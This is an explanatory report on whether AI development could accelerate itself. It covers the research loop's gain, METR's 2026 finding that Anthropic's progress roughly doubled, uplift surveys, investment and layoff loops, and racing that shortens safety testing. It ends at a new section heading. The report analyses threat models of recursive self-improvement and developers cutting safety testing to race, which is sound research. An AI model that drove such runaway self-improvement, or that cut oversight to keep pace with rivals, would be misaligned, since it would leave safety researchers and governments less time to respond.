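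### Why generation time matters as much as gain

Ord lists loops whose generation times range from decades (a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology) to months (a better way of pretraining) to seconds (changes to the software around a model). The fastest loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if everything else stays the same.

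Ord also argues that no measurement of the gain over a limited period can show whether growth will explode in the mathematical sense, with capability reaching infinity at a finite date. Standard economic models assume that the relationship between capability and progress keeps the same form forever, so in these models an elasticity above 1 today guarantees an explosion. Without this assumption, fast growth at one stage can make up for slow growth at another. A gain of 0.59 is some evidence against an explosion, and a gain of 1.1 would be some evidence for one, but it also matters how the gain and the generation time are changing.

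An explosion, in which capability reaches infinity at a finite date, requires trips around the loop to shrink fast enough that their total time is finite, and the improvements to add up to an unlimited total. Suppose the first trip takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. Although each trip is shorter than the last, the total time has no limit, so there is no explosion, however much each trip adds. If the trips shrink very slightly faster, with the nth taking 1/n^1.01 years, all of them fit into about 101 years. Capability then reaches infinity even if the nth trip adds only 1/n.

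Nobody expects real generation times to shrink to zero. Ord thinks it plausible that growth would speed up while AI shortens the loop, settle at a faster but steady exponential rate once the loop can't get any shorter, and then level off. Even a constant speed-up could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed the same, companies would make a decade's progress every year, and safety researchers and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance.

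## What do measurements inside AI companies show?

The estimated gain of 0.59 depends on how much more research a company gets done when its models improve. This is the estimate's weakest input, and only people inside the companies can observe it. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR investigate. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up came from AI. This is the best evidence so far that the AI research loop has a noticeable effect. It is hard to convert into a loop gain, partly because Anthropic withheld much of the evidence and partly because a speed-up and a gain are different quantities.

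### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR did the work between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal figures on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

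The figures covered models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR dated a model by the day most employees could first use it, so unreleased models could go on the same timeline as public ones. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8).

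The real uncertainty is wider than this interval, which covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of scale or of which models to include in the trend. When METR changed its assumption about how difficulty is distributed across test tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Estimates of acceleration are unusually sensitive to the scale, because the way it spaces out hard tasks determines whether a rise from 150 to 160 is as much of an improvement as a rise from 140 to 150. Stretching the top of the scale makes recent progress look faster.

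Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Most of the team still settled on about 2, using evidence beyond the benchmarks, but said that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. Estimating each link in the loop would require roughly these figures. Outsiders can examine the trend in index scores, but they have to trust METR about what caused it and how close the company is to running short of a resource it needs.

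Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

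An episode from August suggests that much can depend on wording. Anthropic's public risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, but put it below a factor of 2. In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just under 2, and the company said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, where AI is plausibly the reason. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it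 "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

### Did AI cause the speed-up?

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, when the trend changed, but is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

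In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist proposes one such factor, the training of reasoning models, which learn through trial and error to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's scores started to rise about twice as fast when it introduced these models in mid-to-late 2024, and coding agents were then far too weak to explain the change. Epoch AI found this earlier acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Anthropic's scores did not accelerate in this way in 2024, but they did so once, by a similar amount, in late 2025. Perhaps the same training method simply produced its gains later at Anthropic.

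This is a good objection. METR's concession about late 2025 partly answers it, and the redacted evidence may answer the rest. The two explanations also make different predictions. If a new training method caused the break, progress should continue at the new, faster pace, as OpenAI's roughly did after 2024. If AI feedback caused it, and that feedback strengthens as models improve, the pace should keep rising.

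The public graph has too few points to decide between them. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it and found that a jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a jump alone explains the public models but does not fit once the unreleased ones are included. dprkay agrees, so they disagree only over whether the pace has risen by nearly two thirds or has nearly doubled.

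Chips for experiments are another possible explanation for the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but researchers also need chips to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy them more chips. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × chips^0.45. If both inputs double, progress doubles, but the extra labour alone would have raised it by only 46 percent. Tadepalli therefore estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

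If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers faster, AI caused that part of the speed-up through its effect on the budget. Someone forecasting total progress should include that part, but someone asking whether progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips should leave it out.

### From a doubling to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI multiplies researchers' output by perhaps 10. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The estimate has three steps, each less certain than the one before.

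Capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth. If compute grows as before and total growth doubles, algorithms must now supply three times as much as they did. If algorithms used to supply two thirds, they must now supply 2.5 times as much. Cotra uses a range of 2–3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it. This calculation holds as long as the old shares are right. METR's own range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up would give 1.6 to 5 if each used to supply half.

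Cotra then assumes that labour and chips matter equally in finding better algorithms. With the same chips, multiplying labour by 4 doubles the pace and multiplying it by 9 triples it, so doubling or tripling the pace requires an uplift of 4–9. This assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and chips. If it were 2, an uplift of about 3–6 would be enough, and if it were 0.5, no uplift would be enough, however large. Extra chips for experiments would also lower the uplift required.

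The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 for this reason but gives no calculation, so the table below includes one. The calculation assumes that algorithmic efficiency used to triple each year and now grows at 2.5 times that rate, that labour and chips matter equally, and that 1 percent more research effort makes discovery 1 percent faster.

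| Months at the faster pace | Uplift needed if the return to research is 1 | Uplift needed if it is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 11 | 8 |
| 4 | 19 | 11 |
| 12 | 169 | 32 |

An uplift of 10 is about right if AI has sustained the faster pace for two months, or for four months if the return to research is 2. If AI has sustained it for a year, the uplift would have to be 169, and nobody at Anthropic reports a gain that large. Either AI became the main cause of the faster pace only recently, or the return to research is well above 1, or something else contributed.

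Cotra notes that an uplift of 10 fits with what Anthropic's staff say. In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The agreement between 10 and 12 is also weak evidence, since other reasonable assumptions in Cotra's calculation could have produced 4 or 30.

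The two figures may not measure the same thing. Cotra's 10 means that researchers think, read, talk and do everything else as though they had ten days for every day that passes outside. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also defines uplift across all work. An uplift of 4 means that the company would be just as happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead do everything, including meetings, four times as fast. Redwood Research thought that even the fourfold gain Anthropic had reported for Mythos Preview was very unlikely by that definition. People voting in a chat poll may be thinking only of the last piece of code they wrote.

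### Trials, surveys and counts of code

A randomised trial avoids relying on people's impressions. METR ran one between February and June 2025, in which it randomly assigned experienced open-source developers to do some tasks with AI and others without. They were 20 percent slower with AI. The result is a useful baseline for early 2025 but is little evidence about the much better tools of late 2026.

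METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but by February 2026 it no longer trusted the results. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do any tasks without AI. Those who refused are probably the ones who benefit most. If AI made half of all developers three times as fast and the other half 1.2 times as fast, the average speedup would be 2.1, but a trial without anyone from the first group would measure 1.2.

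METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up. And some developers now ran several AI agents at once. If someone supervises three agents on three tasks for an hour, it is unclear whether each task took an hour or twenty minutes.

Surveys avoid the problem of refusals but rely on respondents' judgement. METR's 2026 survey, the source of the earlier range of 1.4 to 2 times, asked 349 technical workers how much AI had raised the value of their work. Asking about value should produce lower answers than asking about speed, because people use AI for many tasks they would otherwise have skipped. If AI makes a chart ten times as fast to draw but nobody needed the chart, the gain in value is close to zero.

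Surveys inside companies have had more basic problems. METR (2026) reviewed a February report in which Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey provided little evidence for it, because of the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

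Counting code is a way to measure output without relying on people's own estimates. Anthropic found that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter in 2026 as they had in 2021–2025, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. To see why, suppose engineers used to spend half their time writing code, each useful result needs a fixed amount of code, and AI doesn't speed up the rest of their work. Even if writing code took no time at all, they could only double their results, and therefore their code. An eightfold rise would then mean they were writing at least four times as much code per result.

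METR researcher Thomas Kwa used the eightfold rise in code to try to estimate the uplift. If coding is a poor substitute for the rest of the work, coding must have become at least 23 times as fast to explain the rise, but a much smaller speed-up would explain it if extra code is valuable in its own right. The code count doesn't show which case holds, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

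Data from outside the leading AI companies also suggest that much of the extra code adds little. In 2026 Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. In research, too, AI may increase the amount of code much more than the number of improvements that work.

### A speed-up is not a gain

Even if we knew for certain that AI had doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, we would not know the loop's gain, because the gain depends on how the speed-up changes as the models improve. For example, AI might have made research twice as fast at two companies. If the next two models raise the speed-up to 2.2 and then 2.4 times at one company but leave it unchanged at the other, the second company's loop has stopped reinforcing itself, even though both companies have the same speed-up today.

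If the loop has had time to settle, we can calculate the gain from a doubling. The long-run multiplier is 1 / (1 − gain), so a multiplier of 2 implies a gain of 0.5. But this multiplier applies to algorithmic efficiency. If training compute used to supply half of capability growth and still contributes the same amount, efficiency growth must triple for capability growth to double, which implies a gain of 0.67. Counting only the 80 percent of the increase that METR attributes to AI lowers the gain to about 0.62, close to the 0.59 from the elasticity model.

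However, that calculation assumes that the gain is below 1. Any finite speed-up gives a gain below 1, because a loop with a gain above 1 never settles. The speed-up at Anthropic also appeared within about a year, while a loop with a modest gain takes several years to reach its full effect. The next table shows how much faster efficiency would grow after AI starts to contribute, if the gain stayed constant. Like the earlier calculation of the long-run multiplier, it assumes that outside inputs triple each year, the return to research is 1, and 1 percent more effort makes discovery 0.5 percent faster.

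| Loop gain | Speed-up after one year | After two years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 3 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 2 | 5 | No limit |

On these assumptions, a doubling within a year requires a gain of about 1.2, which is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. If discovery responds twice as readily to effort, a gain of 0.75 would produce the same doubling. A faster doubling therefore points to a stronger loop.

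But the table also assumes that AI's contribution builds up smoothly from nothing, and it may have arrived in a step. If coding agents spread through a company within a few months and quadruple its research labour, progress speeds up at once, regardless of how much later models add. METR's main analysis fits one straight line before October 2025 and a steeper one after it. That looks more like a step than a loop with a constant gain, which would bend the line gradually, but with so few models it would be hard to tell a steep line from a gentle curve.

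We need the uplift at two dates, and the only public figures are poor. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview and a twelvefold gain in October. If these answers are about half a year apart, and the index rose at the 29 points a year that dprkay reads from METR's graph, the uplift grew by about 8 percent per point. This is close to the 9 percent in the elasticity model and well below the 15 percent needed for self-sustaining acceleration. Allowing for chips would lower it further. But the two answers come from different kinds of poll, and replacing the 12 with 30 would raise the figure to about 15 percent.

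Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines each link in the loop. Davidson thinks better models add much more research labour than previously believed, since a moderate rise in the index went with a large rise in labour. Davidson updates less on whether labour can make up for a shortage of chips. A doubling without a visible bottleneck counts against the view that chips already strictly limit progress, but chips could still do so later. If Tadepalli is right that research chips increased too, the doubling is weaker evidence on this point. Davidson also thinks effort may now produce slightly more progress than before, because reinforcement learning made some easy gains available.

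The less someone believes that AI supplied the extra labour, the more they have to believe that progress became easier for some other reason. Davidson is more confident that AI will soon automate its own research than that an intelligence explosion would follow, and remains unsure whether one would.

### The sceptics' case

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (September 2026) estimated that the loop would have to be 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself. If that means a gain of 0.1 to 0.2, AI would raise long-run growth in efficiency by at most a quarter. A gain that low is hard to reconcile with METR's central estimate, published six weeks later, but it would fit the lowest of METR's alternative analyses. Naam also wrote that there were no signs of runaway acceleration and that better data could change that assessment.

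*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time in real use with the length extrapolated from benchmark scores. The extrapolated length is 33 times the real length for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times for Google's. If this ratio were constant, it would not change estimates of the loop's gain, because real and benchmark abilities would still grow at the same rate. But Naam finds that the ratio is growing. If so, each extra index point adds less to real research than the one before, and METR's 1.9 overstates the acceleration that matters for the loop.

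METR's assessment has the same limitation. The benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks with checkable answers, and the best models are close to the top scores on many of these benchmarks. METR is uncertain how far the results carry over to other work. METR also found that AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though staff described "signs of life".

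In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models will become central to AI development but expects friction to weaken the feedback loop. He argues that as a company adds more agents and chips, more of their work is lost or repeated. METR's NanoGPT experiment is a small example. Lambert also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. The elasticity model already includes such an effect, so Lambert's argument would lower the estimate only if the brake became stronger than it has been.

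Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is the most direct reply to Lambert, but it rests on details that Anthropic redacted. Mowshowitz replies that doubters have a poor record. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

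The next year of scores should narrow the disagreement. If Anthropic's models keep improving at about twice the old pace while becoming far more capable, either a one-off step or a gain of roughly 0.5 would explain that pace. A rise to four or five times the old pace without faster growth in chips would be very hard to reconcile with Naam's estimate.

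## How strong are the loops through money, jobs and competition?

Estimates of the AI research loop treat money, staff and chips as outside inputs, but better models bring in money that helps to fund more staff and chips. This economic feedback could push AI development past the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration even if the research loop alone would not reach it. Economists have a good theory of how this might happen, but nobody has measured the gain of the investment loop. There is even less evidence on the loops through jobs and competition.

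### When output pays for research

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* models an economy in which AI does some share of the tasks in every part. AI workers make discoveries that improve algorithms and chips (the technological loop), and they produce goods whose sale pays for more chips (the economic loop). Diminishing returns hold both loops back, since each discovery makes the next one harder. The paper proves that growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about this result, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues express the condition in terms of money. Each dollar spent on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

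A simplified version, with partly invented numbers, shows how the loops combine. Let "AI labour" be the total amount of work AI can do. It rises by 1 percent if algorithmic efficiency, chip speed per dollar, or company spending on chips rises by 1 percent. Suppose AI does all software research, and the return to that research is 0.83, as Epoch AI estimated for the chess program Stockfish. A 1 percent increase in AI labour then leads to a further increase of 0.83 percent, which is below the threshold.

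Now suppose AI also does 5 percent of the work everywhere else, including chip research. One percent more AI labour raises chip research effort by 0.05 percent. If the return to that research is 5, chips improve by 0.25 percent. Output rises by about 0.05 percent, and spending on chips rises with it. The total is now 1.13.

| What AI labour improves | AI does software research only | AI also does 5% of other work | The 5% shrinks to 2% |
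|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Chips | 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Money for chips | 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Joint gain | 0.83 | 1.13 | 0.95 |

The paper's own simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, also combines full automation of software research with 5 percent automation elsewhere. In it, output reaches infinity within six years. Real output can't do that, so the result means growth would become extremely fast before something outside the model stopped it.

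If AI instead does the same share of tasks in every sector, the threshold is only 13 percent. At 8 percent, long-run growth doubles, which corresponds to a gain of 0.5. Chip research matters most because its returns have historically diminished much more slowly than those in other sectors. Automating a task in chip research moves the economy about ten times as far toward explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods.

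These thresholds assume that the tasks AI does never lose importance, however cheap they become. In practice, the tasks that only people can do may slow everything else, so that AI labour adds less and less. The last column of the table shows such a case: the weight of AI labour outside software research falls from 5 to 2 percent, and the joint gain drops below 1. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important but find that AI can offset them by taking over new tasks fast enough. In the example, that means keeping the weight above about 3 percent.

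Davidson and colleagues also say that researchers can observe everything the condition depends on: labour's share of income, the returns to research and the share of tasks that AI does. Governments publish labour's share, but the other two are much harder to measure. The Stockfish data alone are compatible with a return of 0.54, which would lower the joint gain in the middle column from 1.13 to 0.84. Nobody has a good count of automated tasks, which would have to weight each task by its cost and leave out those where a person still does half the work. An economy just above the threshold could still take many decades to reach the explosive phase.

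Forethought estimates the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself once AI has automated the research: about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These odds are judgements that draw on mathematical work by two of the same economists, so they don't independently support the model. But they imply that the chip loops, which have been measured far less than the software loop, may be stronger.

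### What AI companies earn and spend

An AI company's investment loop has three links: a better model brings in money, the money buys chips, and the chips are used to train the next model. Researchers have measured the last link, from compute to benchmark scores, fairly well, but the first link is the least certain.

OpenAI's sales grew by 50 percent between the second and third quarters, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below internal expectations. Someone who looked only at October and November would conclude that releasing a new model adds nothing to revenue.

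But customers compare each model with its rivals, and Google's new model was winning some of them over. Suppose two companies share a market, both improve their models by 10 percent, and each earns 2 percent more because the market grows. The elasticity of revenue with respect to capability is then 0.2. If only one had improved, it might have taken customers from the other and earned 15 percent more, an elasticity of 1.5. The lower figure applies to the industry's investment loop, while the higher one describes a company's incentive to race. Data from a single company usually give a figure in between.

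The revenue figures are also unreliable. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that an earlier figure of about $70 billion included the full value of sales through partners. Comparing the old figure for September with the new one for October would show a 29 percent fall in revenue due only to the change in accounting.

The link from money to chips looks strong, but much of the money doesn't come from AI. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, finds that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together made more than $400 billion in capital investments in 2025, over four times the roughly $97 billion they made in 2020. Most of their cash came from outside the loop, from older businesses such as advertising, retail and ordinary cloud services. Their projected spending for 2026 is above $800 billion, which exceeds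 their combined operating cash flow for the first time, so leases, private loans and other external finance now have to cover the difference.

Anthropic is closer to covering its costs from revenue. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's revenue has overtaken its computing costs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026, but also compute commitments of roughly $800 billion. A company can only make commitments of that size if it expects revenue to keep growing very fast.

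Past spending on chips is weak evidence of how strong the loop is, because investors pay for chips in anticipation of better models. If those investors turn out to be wrong, companies will still have bought the chips, and the data will show heavy investment that produced no revenue.

Surprises are more useful because they change expectations on a known date. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) covers an October surprise that changed investors' information but not OpenAI's models or customers. Researchers could check whether the companies whose shares fell most later ordered fewer chips. The December report on OpenAI's flat revenue is a worse test, because Nvidia's chief executive had faced a Senate hearing the day before, which also hurt AI shares. Nvidia fell 8 percent and the data-centre company CoreWeave 12 percent on the day of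 the report.

Spending could take years to respond to a loss of investor confidence. OpenAI has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round, but Forlini also reports that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet and expects to use up $45 billion this year. At that rate it could keep buying chips for almost three years after investors lost confidence, so a study covering only the first year might find no effect.

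### How much reaches the wider economy

The economic loop in Davidson and colleagues' model also requires AI to raise the output of the whole economy. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimates from a simulation in the Federal Reserve's main economic model that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. Data-centre spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, but about three quarters of the extra spending went on imports, which add nothing to US output.

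Furman's estimate measures the effect of spending on construction and equipment, not the link from capability to output, so it would be the same if the data centres stood empty. It leaves out any productivity gains, of which Furman sees only small and debatable signs.

The estimate does show that one possible route back to AI is very weak. By Furman's figures, an extra dollar spent on data centres adds about 23 cents to GDP. Data centres and their equipment account for about 2.5 percent of GDP, so if they received the same share of the extra output, little more than half a cent would return to them. A balancing loop weakens even this, because the Federal Reserve raises interest rates when the boom adds too much demand, which makes borrowing more expensive for everyone. In the simulation, people form their expectations from past data rather than from what they think AI will be able to do,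 so the main force behind the investment is missing. Furman adds in *What If?* that this model tends to show small responses, partly because its estimates come from calm periods.

A year earlier, Furman had calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025. Fortune (2025) quotes his warning that growth would not have been close to zero without the boom, because lower interest rates and electricity prices might have made up about half of the difference. The 92 percent is an accounting contribution to growth, whereas the 0.3 percent comes from comparing the economy with a simulated one that had no boom. We need the second kind of number to calculate a loop gain.

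### Layoffs and lost customers

Some people fear a spiral in which companies replace workers with AI, the workers spend less, sales fall, and companies cut costs by replacing even more workers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models the first part of this spiral with several identical firms that all depend on workers' spending. A firm that automates a task keeps all the savings in wages, but the loss in sales is shared by every firm in the market.

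In their illustrative example, a task costs 1 in wages or 0.3 with AI. Displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost income, and workers spend half of their income on the firms' goods. Automating the task therefore saves 0.7 but reduces the firms' total sales by 0.35. With seven firms, the one that automates bears only 0.05 of that loss. Each firm automates 65 percent of its tasks, though their joint profits would be highest at 35 percent, and both workers and owners end up worse off.

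This is a trap rather than a feedback loop. In the basic model, each firm does best by automating 65 percent of tasks, however much its rivals automate and however far sales fall. Lower demand cuts profits but gives no firm a reason to automate more. The last link in the supposed loop, from lower demand to more automation, has zero strength, so the loop's gain is also zero.

Falling sales may change how much real firms automate, but the direction isn't obvious. A firm in trouble may be more willing to lay people off, but it also has less money for new systems. Unemployment can push down wages, which makes automation less attractive. In an extension of the model, flexible wages delay the trap without removing it.

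| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces workers | Small and mixed effects overall, with early signs of losses at entry level | Partly measured |
| Displaced workers lose income | Large and lasting losses after earlier layoffs | Measured in the past, assumed for AI |
| Lower incomes reduce sales | A loss of 35 percent of each displaced worker's wage in the example | Assumed |
| Lower sales lead to more automation | No effect in the basic model | Assumed, and the direction is unknown |

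The evidence for the first link is less contradictory than it looks. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that AI's effects on the labour market so far appear small and somewhat mixed, and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), cited by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, found early signs in payroll records that the losses fall disproportionately on entry-level workers. Such a study compares young workers in exposed occupations with other workers. The gap between the two groups can widen while total employment hardly changes, because firms hire more of the other workers. The demand loop depends on the total income that workers lose, which this comparison does not measure.

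Companies' own explanations are weaker evidence. More than 100,000 American technology workers lost their jobs in 2025, and employers cited AI as a main reason in over half of the cases. But an employer that had hired too many people would also have good reason to blame AI. The investment boom also hides some of AI's effect on jobs. Furman estimates that data centres and rising share prices have lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points, so a flat unemployment rate could hide a similar number of jobs lost to AI.

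Nobody has measured how much firms automate in response to falling sales, but we can calculate how strong that response would have to be for a given loop gain. If automating one more percent of tasks cut sales by 0.35 percent, a loop gain of 0.5 would require firms to automate a further 1.4 percent of their tasks for every 1 percent fall in sales, which seems like a lot.

Whether falling sales drive automation matters for policy. In the trap, a universal basic income supports people but doesn't change each firm's incentive to automate, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on automation equal to the lost sales that each firm ignores. If falling sales did drive automation, a basic income would also slow it by keeping sales up.

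### Racing between developers

Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, attributes part of today's investment to a race to be first. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's stock-market filing as making a similar point about research, namely that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Statements like these suggest that developers react to each other, but they don't measure how strongly.

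Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist, developed the best-known equations for such a race to describe how countries arm against each other. If x and y are the armaments of two rivals, then

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which x and y change. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other, and a and b measure how strongly the burden of its own armaments holds each side back. The terms g and h stand for every other reason to arm. For AI, x and y could be two developers' spending, or the number of weeks each has cut from safety testing.

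If y rises by 1 and stays there, x eventually rises by k/a. Likewise, a lasting rise of 1 in x eventually raises y by l/b, so the loop's gain is (k/a) × (l/b). With k and l at 0.3 and a and b at 0.5, k/a and l/b are both 0.6 and the gain is 0.36. An outside push that would raise x by 10 with y fixed then raises it by 15.6. With k and l at 0.6 and a and b unchanged, the gain is 1.44 and the race escalates without limit.

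Richardson tested the equations on the military budgets of the two European alliances between 1909 and 1913. Assuming that the two sides were alike, so that k = l and a = b, and adding the equations together gives

d(x + y)/dt = (k − a)(x + y) + g + h.

When Richardson plotted the yearly increase in the combined budgets against their size, the points lay close to a straight line with a slope of 0.73. But there were only four points, and the slope gives only the difference between k and a. The line would be the same if k were 0 and a were −0.73, in which case each alliance's spending would drive its own growth and neither side would be reacting to the other.

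Later researchers had longer records but similar trouble. Rivals' budgets tend to rise together, governments set them well in advance, and military accounts are often secret or hard to convert into a common currency. Studies of Greece and Turkey disagree about whether either country responds to the other. AI involves more rivals, which raises the number of reaction strengths to estimate from two for a pair of rivals to 20 for five developers. It also isn't clear whether a developer reacts to a rival's latest model, its chip orders or a rumour about its next release.

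A burst of releases is weak evidence of racing. Google and Amazon both released models within about two weeks in late 2026, soon after OpenAI's GPT-6.2. They may have been hurrying because of each other, but the reflection problem arises here too, since new chips, training methods and investors' money reach many developers at once. Training a large model takes months, so a company would struggle to respond to a rival's November model by training a new one for December, but it could cut testing short and release a model it already has. Testing times would therefore be better evidence of racing than release dates.

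Competition can also slow a developer down. A developer that loses customers to a rival has more reason to hurry but less money for chips and staff. A study that measured only how fast each company progressed would combine the two effects and might find no reaction to competition.

### A shock to some developers

A shock that directly affects only some developers could separate the effects of racing from those of shared causes. One candidate is a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese developers had been using such chips remotely without importing them. Unnamed sources cited by The Business Times (2026), in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown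 threaten Chinese AI model development*, say that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

Suppose the time between Chinese developers' releases does double, and American developers respond by testing each model for 10 percent longer. If nothing else has changed, the reaction strength is about 0.1. If past releases came close together only because of shared causes, American testing times should stay the same. Developers whose customers also buy Chinese models would have the most reason to test for longer, so researchers could compare them with developers who face little Chinese competition. This comparison would remove the effect of anything that changed for all American companies at once, including new chips and the pauses that some developers announced that autumn.

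The comparison could still go wrong in several ways. The chips that Chinese developers give up may go to American developers, directly speeding up their work. If that shortened testing by 5 percent while weaker competition lengthened it by 10 percent, researchers would see only a 5 percent increase. Chinese companies may have rushed out models before the rule took effect, and the US government may grant many of the licences. There will also be few releases to study. If five American developers each release a major model every three months, researchers will have only 20 releases from a year.

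Even a clean result of zero would not show that American developers ignore each other, because they may watch Chinese companies less closely than they watch each other. A positive result would measure only the American reaction. The loop's gain also depends on how Chinese developers react to American ones, and researchers could learn that only from a shock on the American side. If the American reaction were 0.1 and the Chinese reaction 0.5, the gain would be their product, 0.05, and racing between the two countries would add about 5 percent to an initial push.

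## Do AI models and their users amplify each other's errors?

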